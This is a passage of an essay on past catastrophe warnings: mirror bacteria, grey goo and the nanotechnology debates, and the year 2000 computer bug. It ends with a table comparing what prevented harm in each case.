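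In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause a catastrophe. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and might not respond properly to reversed ones. Most antibiotics would not work. The viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria either. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. The scientists concluded that nobody should create them, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

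Some of those who signed had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves, much as Berg had wanted to do the SV40 experiment. In February 2019 about thirty biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites (Stephen Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded two grants that year, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

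That work seems to have stopped, though nobody can be sure that every laboratory has. Members of the working group behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, scientists have halted all research aimed at making mirror bacteria. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, found no sign that anyone was pursuing it and reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, sound less certain, noting that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. The accounts may not conflict, because a laboratory can state a goal and later drop it.

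Scientists still disagree about the size of the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and probably not survive well. They could not digest many ordinary nutrients because the molecules have the wrong handedness for them. The scientists who issued the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that bacteria with few enemies could spread even if they grew slowly. Biologists settled a similar question about K-12 by feeding it to volunteers and mice, but doing the same with mirror bacteria would require creating the organism that the warning was meant to prevent. Researchers can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by studying how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

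The more practical dispute is over which steps toward a mirror cell to forbid. Hardly anyone wants to ban mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO reports that some scientists would stop before a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, because a laboratory that had one would have overcome one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and a broad moratorium would be premature. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports that Sven Klussmann, who founded a pharmaceutical company, also warned against restricting research too early.

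Some people are also suspicious of the motives behind the warnings. According to Ornes, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, began funding research into biological dangers including mirror life in 2019. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a meeting in Geneva that year where participants asked who was paying for the warnings as well as the science. The question is fair, but the source of the money has no bearing on whether an immune system would recognise a mirror bacterium.

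Giving up mirror bacteria should mean losing much less than giving up recombinant DNA would have. WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without the bacteria. There is also more time, because cloning was already easy in 1974, whereas *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away. For now, it would be too difficult to make even if nobody had agreed to stop.

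That protection will weaken as biologists learn to build ordinary cells from scratch and to make larger mirror molecules. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra and colleagues urge the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They also urge it to work with China on shared limits before either country can create mirror life. They advise against secrecy because it could make each government suspect the other of building a weapon.

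## Self-replicating nanomachines and "grey goo"

Some people feared that machines the size of bacteria would copy themselves out of whatever they found until nothing else was alive. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the worry back to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, but the engineer K. Eric Drexler made it famous. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) warned that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts for nanotechnology, the engineering of things a few billionths of a metre across, called this the grey goo problem.

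### The assembler and its arithmetic

Drexler's *assembler* is a robot arm about a hundred atoms long, mounted on a box. Conveyors bring it molecules. A device reads instructions from a tape, a long molecule whose bumps work like the holes in a punched card. The arm presses each molecule into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it to the growing structure. In the parts list that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, each arm has about a million atoms and a simple computer has 100 million. Drexler estimated that a machine that could copy itself would need under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

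If every copy also starts copying, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which leaves time for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

If only the first machine made copies, it would have made 36 in that time. Drexler calculated that the doubling population would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days.

A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the 69 billion machines would together weigh little more than a milligram. The danger comes from the next hundred or so doublings, where the assumptions are hardest to defend. Drexler's machines float in a bottle of chemicals that supplies their fuel and building material, and he noted that the chemicals would run out long before the machines outweighed the planet. Outdoors, the machines would have to break down wood, leaves and soil, which requires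 much more equipment than using pure ingredients.

The arithmetic also assumes that every copy works. If only half of them did, the working population would grow by 50% per cycle, and ten hours would produce about 2 million machines instead of 69 billion. If one in ten worked, there would be 31. If a single misplaced atom were fatal, an error rate of one per billion atoms would leave only about 37% of the copies working. Drexler proposed giving each machine spare parts and several sets of instructions to compare with one another. That would help, but the extra parts would make each copy slower to build.

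Drexler defended the copying speed by pointing out that a fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second. But such an enzyme repeats one simple reaction, while a ribosome, which has to follow instructions, adds only about 20 amino acids a second to a protein. Bacteria can still divide in 20 minutes because thousands of ribosomes work at once. So a copying time of 1,000 seconds isn't absurd, but a machine would probably need many arms, not just a few, to achieve it.

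### Bill Joy and the calls for control

The warning reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* (Joy, 2000). Joy writes that he enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s but then heard from physicists that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". That was a big leap, because wiring molecules into a circuit differs from making an arm that can build another arm.

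Joy thought assemblers would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because making them would take knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities. The difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium had done most to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and if Joy was right, assemblers would face no similar obstacle. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, but Joy feared that the shield itself might attack the biosphere. Joy called instead for "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies, with inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale. Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was an awkward choice because the Soviet Union had run a secret programme.

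Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, also called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until scientists had settled the safety questions. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American advocacy group, expected assemblers within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control their development. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the opposing case, that a ban would fail and mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences.

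No government banned assemblers. A ban would have prevented nothing, because nobody was close to building an assembler.

### Waste heat

Robert Freitas, then at Zyvex, a Texas company founded to build assemblers, answered Joy's essay with *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He calculated how fast machines could eat the living world, a process he called ecophagy. The smallest plausible machine would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed the process down and someone released machines in many places at once, it could take as little as three hours.

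But building things releases heat. Freitas assumed 100 million joules (100 megajoules, or MJ) for each kilogram of new machines, a figure from Drexler's own technical work. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter on Earth, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature *T*, measured in kelvins. It also has to radiate away the energy it receives from the sun. The time needed is therefore the total heat divided by the planet's spare capacity to radiate it:

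time in seconds ≈ 5 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

In this simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth's surface normally averages 281 kelvins, or 8°C. For a warming of 4°C caused by the machines, the formula gives a time of about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months. Faster machines would make the planet hotter.

| Average surface temperature | Time needed at 100 MJ per kg | Time needed at 0.1 MJ per kg |
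|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 16 days | 23 minutes |

The last column uses Drexler's theoretical minimum for machines that waste almost no energy. Freitas knew of no design that came close to it and doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has refined for billions of years. Plants take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

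Like the physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere, Freitas compared the heat a runaway process would produce with the heat that could escape. Burning air would have lost heat faster than it produced it and gone out, but the waste heat from grey goo would only slow the machines down and make them visible to satellites. Someone would still have to stop them, and Freitas proposed using defensive nanomachines, which would need to be about as advanced as the attackers and ready beforehand.

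One of Freitas's scenarios leaves very little time to respond. Airborne, solar-powered machines that built copies of themselves from carbon dioxide could blot out the sun about two days after a single machine escaped. Existing instruments could detect the first 1% of dimming, but complete darkness would follow about three and a half hours later. Improved dust monitors might give earlier warning. Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life out of non-biological parts.

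### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought none of this could happen because assemblers were impossible. He had become interested in nanotechnology through Drexler's book and was now a leading advocate of government funding for the field. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters that he and Drexler exchanged.

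Smalley had set out two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. In a chemical reaction, around a dozen atoms shift position together within about a nanometre. Smalley argued that an assembler would need a finger for each atom, and that the fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach.

Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, and bonds between neighbouring atoms would keep the rest of the molecule in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

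Drexler was right that molecular machines don't have to grip every atom separately, because the ribosome doesn't. In 2003, physicists in Japan used the tip of a microscope needle to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and to put one back, so the tip was neither too fat nor too sticky for that job. Stickiness is still a problem for many combinations of atoms, but a designer can look for a tip that holds an atom less tightly than its destination does.

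Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but used it against Drexler. He wrote that enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that water would destroy, and that they have never made steel or a silicon crystal. He argued that an assembler that depended on enzymes would be a kind of living thing, with all the weaknesses of one, and that if it didn't depend on them, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Smalley overstated enzymes' dependence on water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. But he was right to ask about the chemistry, because Drexler's designs called for hard, dry materials like diamond.

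Drexler's answer was "machine-phase" chemistry. Molecules in a liquid drift about and may react with anything they meet, but conveyors in a molecular factory would carry each one to a chosen partner, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Drexler said calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* showed that such a factory could carry out a million steps a second as reliably as a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

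The letters could not settle that last point. An assembler that can copy itself needs a set of reliable reactions broad enough to make all its own parts, and Drexler had calculations but no demonstration. The economist Robin Hanson judges in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and The New Atlantis (2004) reported that nobody had made a scientific case against it that held up. But a design can contain no known error and still fail when built. The designers of Castle Bravo were right about the reactions they included but missed another that mattered. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems might reach.

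The physicist Richard Jones made a better objection than the "fingers" argument. At the scale of molecules, heat shakes everything violently, surfaces rearrange themselves and parts stick together. Living cells use these effects in their soft, flexible machines, whereas Drexler's rigid gears would have to work despite them. Jones's objection suggests that assemblers would be very hard to build, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

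Smalley wrote in his last letter that Drexler and his circle had "scared our children". He had just read essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom were afraid of self-copying robots. Yet neither man wanted the research to stop. Drexler thought the dangers made it urgent for the United States and its allies to develop the technology first.

### Why a factory need not run wild

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that even if assemblers are possible, a manufacturer has no use for one that can function in the wild.

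Such a machine would have to find and digest natural materials, collect energy, carry a full set of instructions for building itself and perhaps move around. Each ability adds parts and slows production. A factory needs none of these abilities if its arms are bolted in place and it receives purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. It could still make a second factory, and those two could make two more, so production would grow just as fast as in the 1986 example. But production would stop if someone cut off the supplies. Freitas had mentioned a related safeguard, the "broadcast architecture", in which machines carry no instructions and build only from those sent by a central computer.

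Phoenix and Drexler concluded that runaway copying would take deliberate and difficult engineering and would not happen by accident. Drexler had retreated considerably from his 1986 view that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues.

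The argument that grey goo is unlikely to arise by accident is convincing. A machine designed to work on pure chemicals is very unlikely to gain the ability to digest natural materials through a copying error. The laboratory bacterium K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic for a similar reason.

Someone might still want to build a machine that could live in the wild. People write computer viruses for no profit, and *Engines of Creation* suggested that governments might use replicators for a kind of germ warfare. Joy pointed out that a designer might limit such a weapon to one region or one group of people, so that it would not destroy its owner too. Phoenix and Drexler considered deliberate abuse a more serious danger than accidents.

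In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology at the British government's request. They had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-copying machines were possible, and no mainstream interest in developing them. Their recommendations dealt mostly with *nanoparticles*, tiny specks of ordinary substances that companies already put in sunscreens and other products. They advised regulators to treat these particles as new chemicals, and advised against releasing them into the environment until more was known. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes the particles' health and environmental effects as the one issue on which a broad consensus was forming.

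### Where the money went

Governments spent a great deal on nanotechnology in these years, but hardly any of it on assemblers. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, and in December 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for the field over four years. The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing as Drexler envisioned it, while the industry was planning products more like stain-resistant trousers. In a later preface to his book, Drexler recalled that the programme had looked from a distance like his own vision on a larger scale. In a 2015 interview with the foundation Open Philanthropy, he said that "nanotechnology" often meant largely unrelated work on materials and small devices.

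The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, blames the fear of grey goo for this. It says Joy's essay threatened the government's funding, and Smalley tried to protect it by declaring assemblers impossible. If that is right, Joy's warning helped prevent the technology, though not in the way he intended. Smalley did worry about public support, but he also had scientific objections. Funding agencies also had a simpler reason to prefer materials research, which could produce results within the length of a grant.

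The few attempts to build assemblers suggest that they would not exist even if the money had gone to them. Zyvex set out in 1997 to build one and ended up selling microscope tools and stronger materials. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond atom by atom. His group learned to flip pairs of atoms on a silicon surface but did not build a diamond structure. These efforts were small, and a programme costing billions would surely have got further. But it would have had to get much further to produce a machine that could copy itself, and further still to produce one that could do so in a forest.

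Technical difficulty was therefore the main reason that grey goo never appeared. Market economics also discouraged development, because no investor could expect a return on an assembler within a reasonable time, and the first useful assemblers would not need to survive outside controlled conditions. The warning's premise, that a laboratory accident could release a machine able to consume the biosphere, was also partly faulty. Deliberate prevention had almost no effect. The Foresight Institute published voluntary safety guidelines for replicators, but nobody had built one.

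A deliberately built replicator might still be harmful, since difficulty can delay a harm for decades without making it impossible. In the first letter, Drexler reminded Smalley of his own remark that scientists who call something possible usually underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are usually wrong. Drexler did underestimate how long his forecasts would take, and Smalley may yet be wrong that such replicators are impossible.

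### Molecular machines today

Nobody had built an assembler by December 2026, but chemists have made simpler molecular machines that follow instructions. In 2013 David Leigh's group, then at the University of Manchester, made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. Each amino acid took about half a day. In 2023 a group led from New York University reported robots made of folded DNA that could build copies of themselves. The researchers had to supply ready-made DNA parts and drive each step by changing the temperature and shining ultraviolet light on the mixture. The copying stopped if they did, which is how Phoenix and Drexler had said a sensible design would work.

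Protein design has advanced faster, largely because of AI. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. In 2025 his laboratory used AI to design enzymes that carry out a reaction in several steps, which designers had long found difficult. That September, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported viruses with whole genomes generated by an AI model. They tested about 300 designs and found 16 that could infect *E. coli*. The viruses can multiply only by using the machinery of the bacteria they infect.

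This progress fits both sides of the 2003 debate. All these machines work in water and use biological molecules, as Smalley said they would have to. But Drexler had proposed starting with such machines and using them to build harder, drier ones. Nobody has got far with that step. For now, a dangerous self-replicator is more likely to come from biology, as the warning about mirror bacteria suggests.

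The old forecasts have not come true. Joy's 20 years ended in 2020. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, but it is not. People who follow the subject now commonly expect assemblers to take decades or even centuries, if they are possible at all, unless AI speeds up the work. Drexler already expected in 1986 that automated engineering systems would bring assemblers sooner, and AI that can design enzymes is a modest version of what he had in mind.

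### The comparison with AI

Some sceptics consider the grey goo scare the closest parallel to present fears about AI. In both cases, technically minded people warned of a machine that would escape control and destroy everything, predicted it within a decade or two, feared an arms race and called for strict international control. Some of the same people were involved in both. Drexler discussed thinking machines and replicators in the same chapter, and Freitas's acknowledgements in his paper include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI.

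The overlap is real, but it is weak evidence about whether either danger is real. It also obscures disagreements, since Drexler now doubts that highly capable AI has to be a single agent pursuing its own goals, which is the form Yudkowsky fears. More importantly, the two technologies are at different stages. The grey goo warning was about a device that nobody could build and hardly anyone would pay for, whereas companies already build and sell capable AI systems. Technical difficulty and lack of demand, which did most to prevent grey goo, therefore offer much less protection against whatever dangers AI may have.

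## The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 problem could do harm without any new invention, because the fault was already in millions of computers. Their owners spent a vast sum on repairs before 1 January 2000. Very little went seriously wrong that day, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs were the reason.

### Two missing digits

Early programmers usually stored a year as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. Punched cards held only 80 characters, computer memory was expensive, and few programmers expected their work to last until the end of the century. To find someone's age, a program subtracted the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1965, this worked in 1999:

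99 − 65 = 34

A year later it did not:

00 − 65 = −65

A pension program might reject the negative age, stop running, or drop the minus sign and start paying a pension to a 35-year-old. Programs that compared dates could also go wrong. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) repeats a story that in the late 1980s a computer at Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, rejected a delivery of tinned meat because it read the expiry year 2000 as 1900.

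Programmers could fix the problem by storing all four digits of the year, but then they also had to change every connected program and file. Many chose a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program keeps two digits and reads, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postpones the problem until dates pass the end of the window, which in this example is 2019.

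The hardest faults to find were in *embedded systems*, the small computers inside lifts, pumps, factory machines and power stations. Thomas cites a British government figure of about 7 billion such systems in 1996. Owners often didn't know which ones kept track of the date.

### The predictions

Forecasts ranged from a nuisance to the end of civilisation. The research company Forrester expected 300 of the world's largest corporations to have serious failures in essential systems, according to Archives of IT. The economist Edward Yardeni predicted severe economic damage, and the Christian writer Gary North expected modern society to collapse.

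The International Y2K Cooperation Center coordinated national repair programmes with United Nations backing and World Bank money. Its final report (2000) listed the main dangers. Payroll, benefit and stock-control systems might stop, or send wrong figures to one another. Electricity, telephones and hospitals might fail, and frightened people might withdraw all the cash from banks. Errors in missile-warning systems might lead armed forces to react by mistake.

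People feared that a warning system would fail and a government would think it was under attack, though missiles could not launch themselves, as Umpleby explains in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017). American and Russian officers therefore watched the same screens at a centre in Colorado over the new year, and engineers repaired the date fault in the hotlines between the White House and the Kremlin. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), deputy defense secretary John Hamre argued that a date fault might blank a screen but would not make it show imaginary missiles, which the Soviet system had in effect done in 1983. Officers facing a blank screen would also have noticed that the other side's bombers and submarines had not moved.

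Official forecasts had become calmer by the end of 1999. In November President Bill Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. But the engineers were still unsure. Umpleby quotes Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute, who said afterwards that they had thought the American grid would work but "might have missed something".

### What the repairs cost

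Nobody knows what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected estimates from the US Commerce Department, the research companies Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC), and a *Newsweek* journalist. The Cooperation Center gave another estimate.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
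| Commerce Department | United States | $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| Cooperation Center | Private companies worldwide | $200 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Gartner's upper figure for the United States alone is higher than the Center's figure for all the world's companies. Organisations had no common way of estimating the cost, and many assumed a dollar for each line of code. Many also replaced old computers they would soon have replaced anyway, and it is unclear how much of that spending belongs in the total. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor.

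### The countries that started late

If the danger was as great as forecast, places that did little about it should have suffered losses close to H₀, in the notation for precautions. The usual examples of such places are Italy, Russia and South Korea, along with small firms everywhere. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) notes in *The Y2K scare* that Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and that its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was.

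Faults did appear in all three countries. Italian courthouse computers got prisoners' dates wrong by a century, a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900. The Senate committee could not confirm that the date change caused every incident on its list, and found no serious disruption anywhere.

Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He argues that owners should have repaired the few systems that must never stop and fixed the rest only when they failed, a policy called "fix on failure". Many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States did roughly this. The White House council in charge of the problem had worried about them but heard of few failures. It explained that businesses fix most faults before outsiders notice. Quiggin takes this as an admission that fixing on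 failure worked.

Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before the date. Many organisations started their financial year 2000 during 1999, and Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999. On that estimate, 2000 should have had about twice as many failures as 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

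That inference is too strong. If the true expectation was one critical failure in 1999 and two in 2000, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none in 1999. The early failures were also mostly in accounting systems that use future dates, so they were weak evidence about machines that use only the current date.

Quiggin is more persuasive about why people might have overspent. A manager who recommended waiting would get little thanks for saving money but would be blamed if a computer failed. Because of the prevention paradox, a manager who repaired everything could always credit the repairs when little went wrong. Lawsuits strengthened this incentive, especially in the United States, and Quiggin thinks this helps explain why alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries. But a motive to overspend doesn't show how much of the spending was unnecessary.

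### What the engineers found

Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, answers sceptics by listing faults that engineers found and fixed in time. One would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. A Swedish nuclear plant set its computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did the same at a car factory in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out.

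The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers. About 83 used dates, and roughly three of those (4%) had a fault. Kraft could not have identified those few without testing, and it would have had to destroy any food that a faulty controller might have undercooked.

At least one date fault in an earlier leap year was serious, although Quiggin suggests that such faults must have been too minor to report. On 31 December 1996, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366, got zero, and shut everything down, damaging the equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard in time and took manual control.

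Countries that started late benefited from other people's discoveries. According to Umpleby, only six to eight companies made the control systems that worried engineers most, which balance loads in power, water and gas networks, so later customers could use what earlier ones had found. Repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, because programmers had written tools that automated most of the work.

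Multinational companies also repaired more systems abroad than governments realised. When Italy's coordinator finally asked the main utilities about their systems, they replied that the work was done. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* reports that Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for Italian radio and paging networks. Italy's spending was also not that low. IDC's figures, which Thomas reproduces, put it at $2.5 billion for 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States.

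Some owners avoided the fault without repairing it by turning their computers' clocks back to 1972, when dates fell on the same days of the week as in 2000. Operators in Russia and Ukraine ran power stations by hand. Hamre admitted that American officials had probably overestimated how much other countries depended on computers.

Quiggin replies that this last explanation may work for very poor countries but not for Italy, and that countries with older computers should have had more trouble than others. He also asks why Australia didn't wait too, if late starters could copy other countries' solutions. That is a fair criticism of Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to find the faults and write the tools first.

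Bulgaria supports Quiggin's argument better than Italy does. On the Cooperation Center's index, which adjusts spending for the number of computers in a country, Bulgaria spent $2 and Sweden $318, but their results were not obviously different. Late starters' lower costs and use of manual controls could explain part of the gap in spending, but probably not all.

### Sheffield and the spy satellites

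The worst documented failure in Britain lasted more than four months. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a program called PathLAN, which took each pregnant woman's age, blood test results and other details and estimated her risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From 4 January 2000 the program got the women's ages wrong. It classed about 150 women, most over 35, as low risk when their risk was high. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions.

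Staff noticed odd results but assumed that a different mix of women was coming in. An official inquiry blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well for years. Thomas writes that a health visitor uncovered the error after noticing an unusual number of babies born with Down's syndrome. The Independent reported that a routine audit found it on 24 May. This is more likely, because the women had taken the test at 14 to 18 weeks and most would still have been pregnant by then.

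The Sheffield case is a good argument against relying on fix on failure, which works only if somebody notices the failure. People notice at once when a cash register won't open, but they may miss a wrong number that looks reasonable.

The most serious American failure was in a system that engineers had already repaired. At midnight Greenwich time, a ground station lost the ability to process data from reconnaissance satellites, although it could still control them. Hamre said engineers had tested the station only in segments because it was always in use, and the segments worked separately but failed together. Staff had a backup running within hours and restored full service by the night of 2 January, but some data was permanently lost. Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* says the *Chicago Tribune* described American photo satellites as all but blind for nearly three days,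 which the Pentagon denied. Hamre said the backup had recovered more than half the usual data from the start.

### How much the repairs prevented

Repairs are probably the main reason banks, insurers and large payroll systems had few serious problems. Nearly all their calculations used dates, and engineers found thousands of faults there before 2000. Without the repairs, there could have been months of wrong bills, missed payments and stopped production lines.

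It deserves much less credit for the absence of blackouts and general collapse. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests a year later suggested 0.001%. For 7 billion devices, the first estimate implies at least 140 million failures and the second about 70,000. The Cooperation Center adds that a "failure" in a power or telephone network often meant a wrong date in a report, not a loss of service. The most frightening forecasts were therefore based largely on a false assumption. Quiggin is probably right that much of the work spent checking minor equipment was unnecessary, though it took testing to find that out.

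Better data could have narrowed the dispute. Owners could have kept unrepaired copies of a random sample of their systems, set the clocks forward, and recorded what broke and how long it took to fix. Researchers could also have compared firms that used the same software. Some shops, for example, had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment program, and charged customers twice. A large survey of such cases would have shown how much harm doing nothing caused, but Quiggin found in 2005 that no government had seriously evaluated its programme.

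The existing failure reports are a poor basis for comparing countries. The Senate committee counted 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, that reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many. Japan required its institutions to report every glitch that might be related to the date, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its list is one of the longest in the committee's report, perhaps only because it kept better records.

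### Why repair was possible

Engineers knew exactly what the fault was and could often reproduce it in advance by changing a clock, as Chrysler did. No one could postpone the deadline. By 1997 most accounting firms had warned their clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company that could not show its essential systems would work. These warnings got the attention of directors who had left the matter to technicians.

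Most of the prevention was deliberate but not required by regulation, because the owners of faulty computers expected to bear the losses themselves. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than 1% of a company's operating revenue, while failure might have meant bankruptcy. The US Congress helped mainly by protecting companies from lawsuits if they shared information. A bank could repair its own programs without waiting for a treaty, and its rivals gained nothing by leaving theirs broken. By contrast, a country that banned CFCs alone risked losing business to producers elsewhere.

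These incentives were weaker where someone else would bear the loss. The hospital in Sheffield was responsible for its software, but the women it tested suffered most from the error.

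## What prevented harm in each case, compared

No other case has quite the same explanation as the year 2000 problem, and in most of them several causes helped prevent harm. For each case, the table starts with the cause that seems to have prevented the most harm, judged by the counterfactual test. The strength of evidence is for that explanation, not for the original warning.

| Case | Main cause | Contributing causes | Strength of evidence | What became of the harm |
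|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Faulty premise | None | Very strong | Never possible |
| Collider disasters | Faulty premise | None | Strong for black holes and strangelets, weaker for vacuum decay | Almost certainly never possible |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Faulty premise about what governments wanted | Deliberate prevention, technical difficulty | Strong for some countries, moderate overall | Reduced |
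| Nuclear war | Probably deliberate prevention, through deterrence | Luck, perhaps a faulty premise | Weak | Prevented so far |
| Supersonic airliners | Market economics | Regulation of noise | Strong | Prevented so far |
| CFCs | Regulation | Market economics (cheap substitutes in spray cans), luck | Strong | Reduced |
| Recombinant DNA | Faulty premise | Deliberate prevention, for bacteria hardier than K-12 | Strong for K-12, weak for other bacteria | Almost certainly never possible with K-12 |
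| Grey goo | Technical difficulty | Market economics, a partly faulty premise | Strong | Delayed, if it is possible at all |
| Year 2000 problem | Deliberate prevention | Faulty premise about embedded chips | Moderate | Reduced, though general collapse was never likely |

### The hardest entries

The entry for nuclear war is the least certain. Deterrence fits the term "deliberate prevention" only loosely, because governments built their arsenals to threaten each other, not because Snow or Kahn had warned them. But leaders who held back did so because they expected a catastrophe if they attacked. If Mueller is right that they would have avoided a world war even without the bomb, the main cause was the prediction's faulty premise. Luck could also be considered the main cause. Deterrence is listed first because it had to work every day for decades, while luck mattered on a few occasions. But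 if both were necessary, removing either would have led to war, so the counterfactual test can't rank them.

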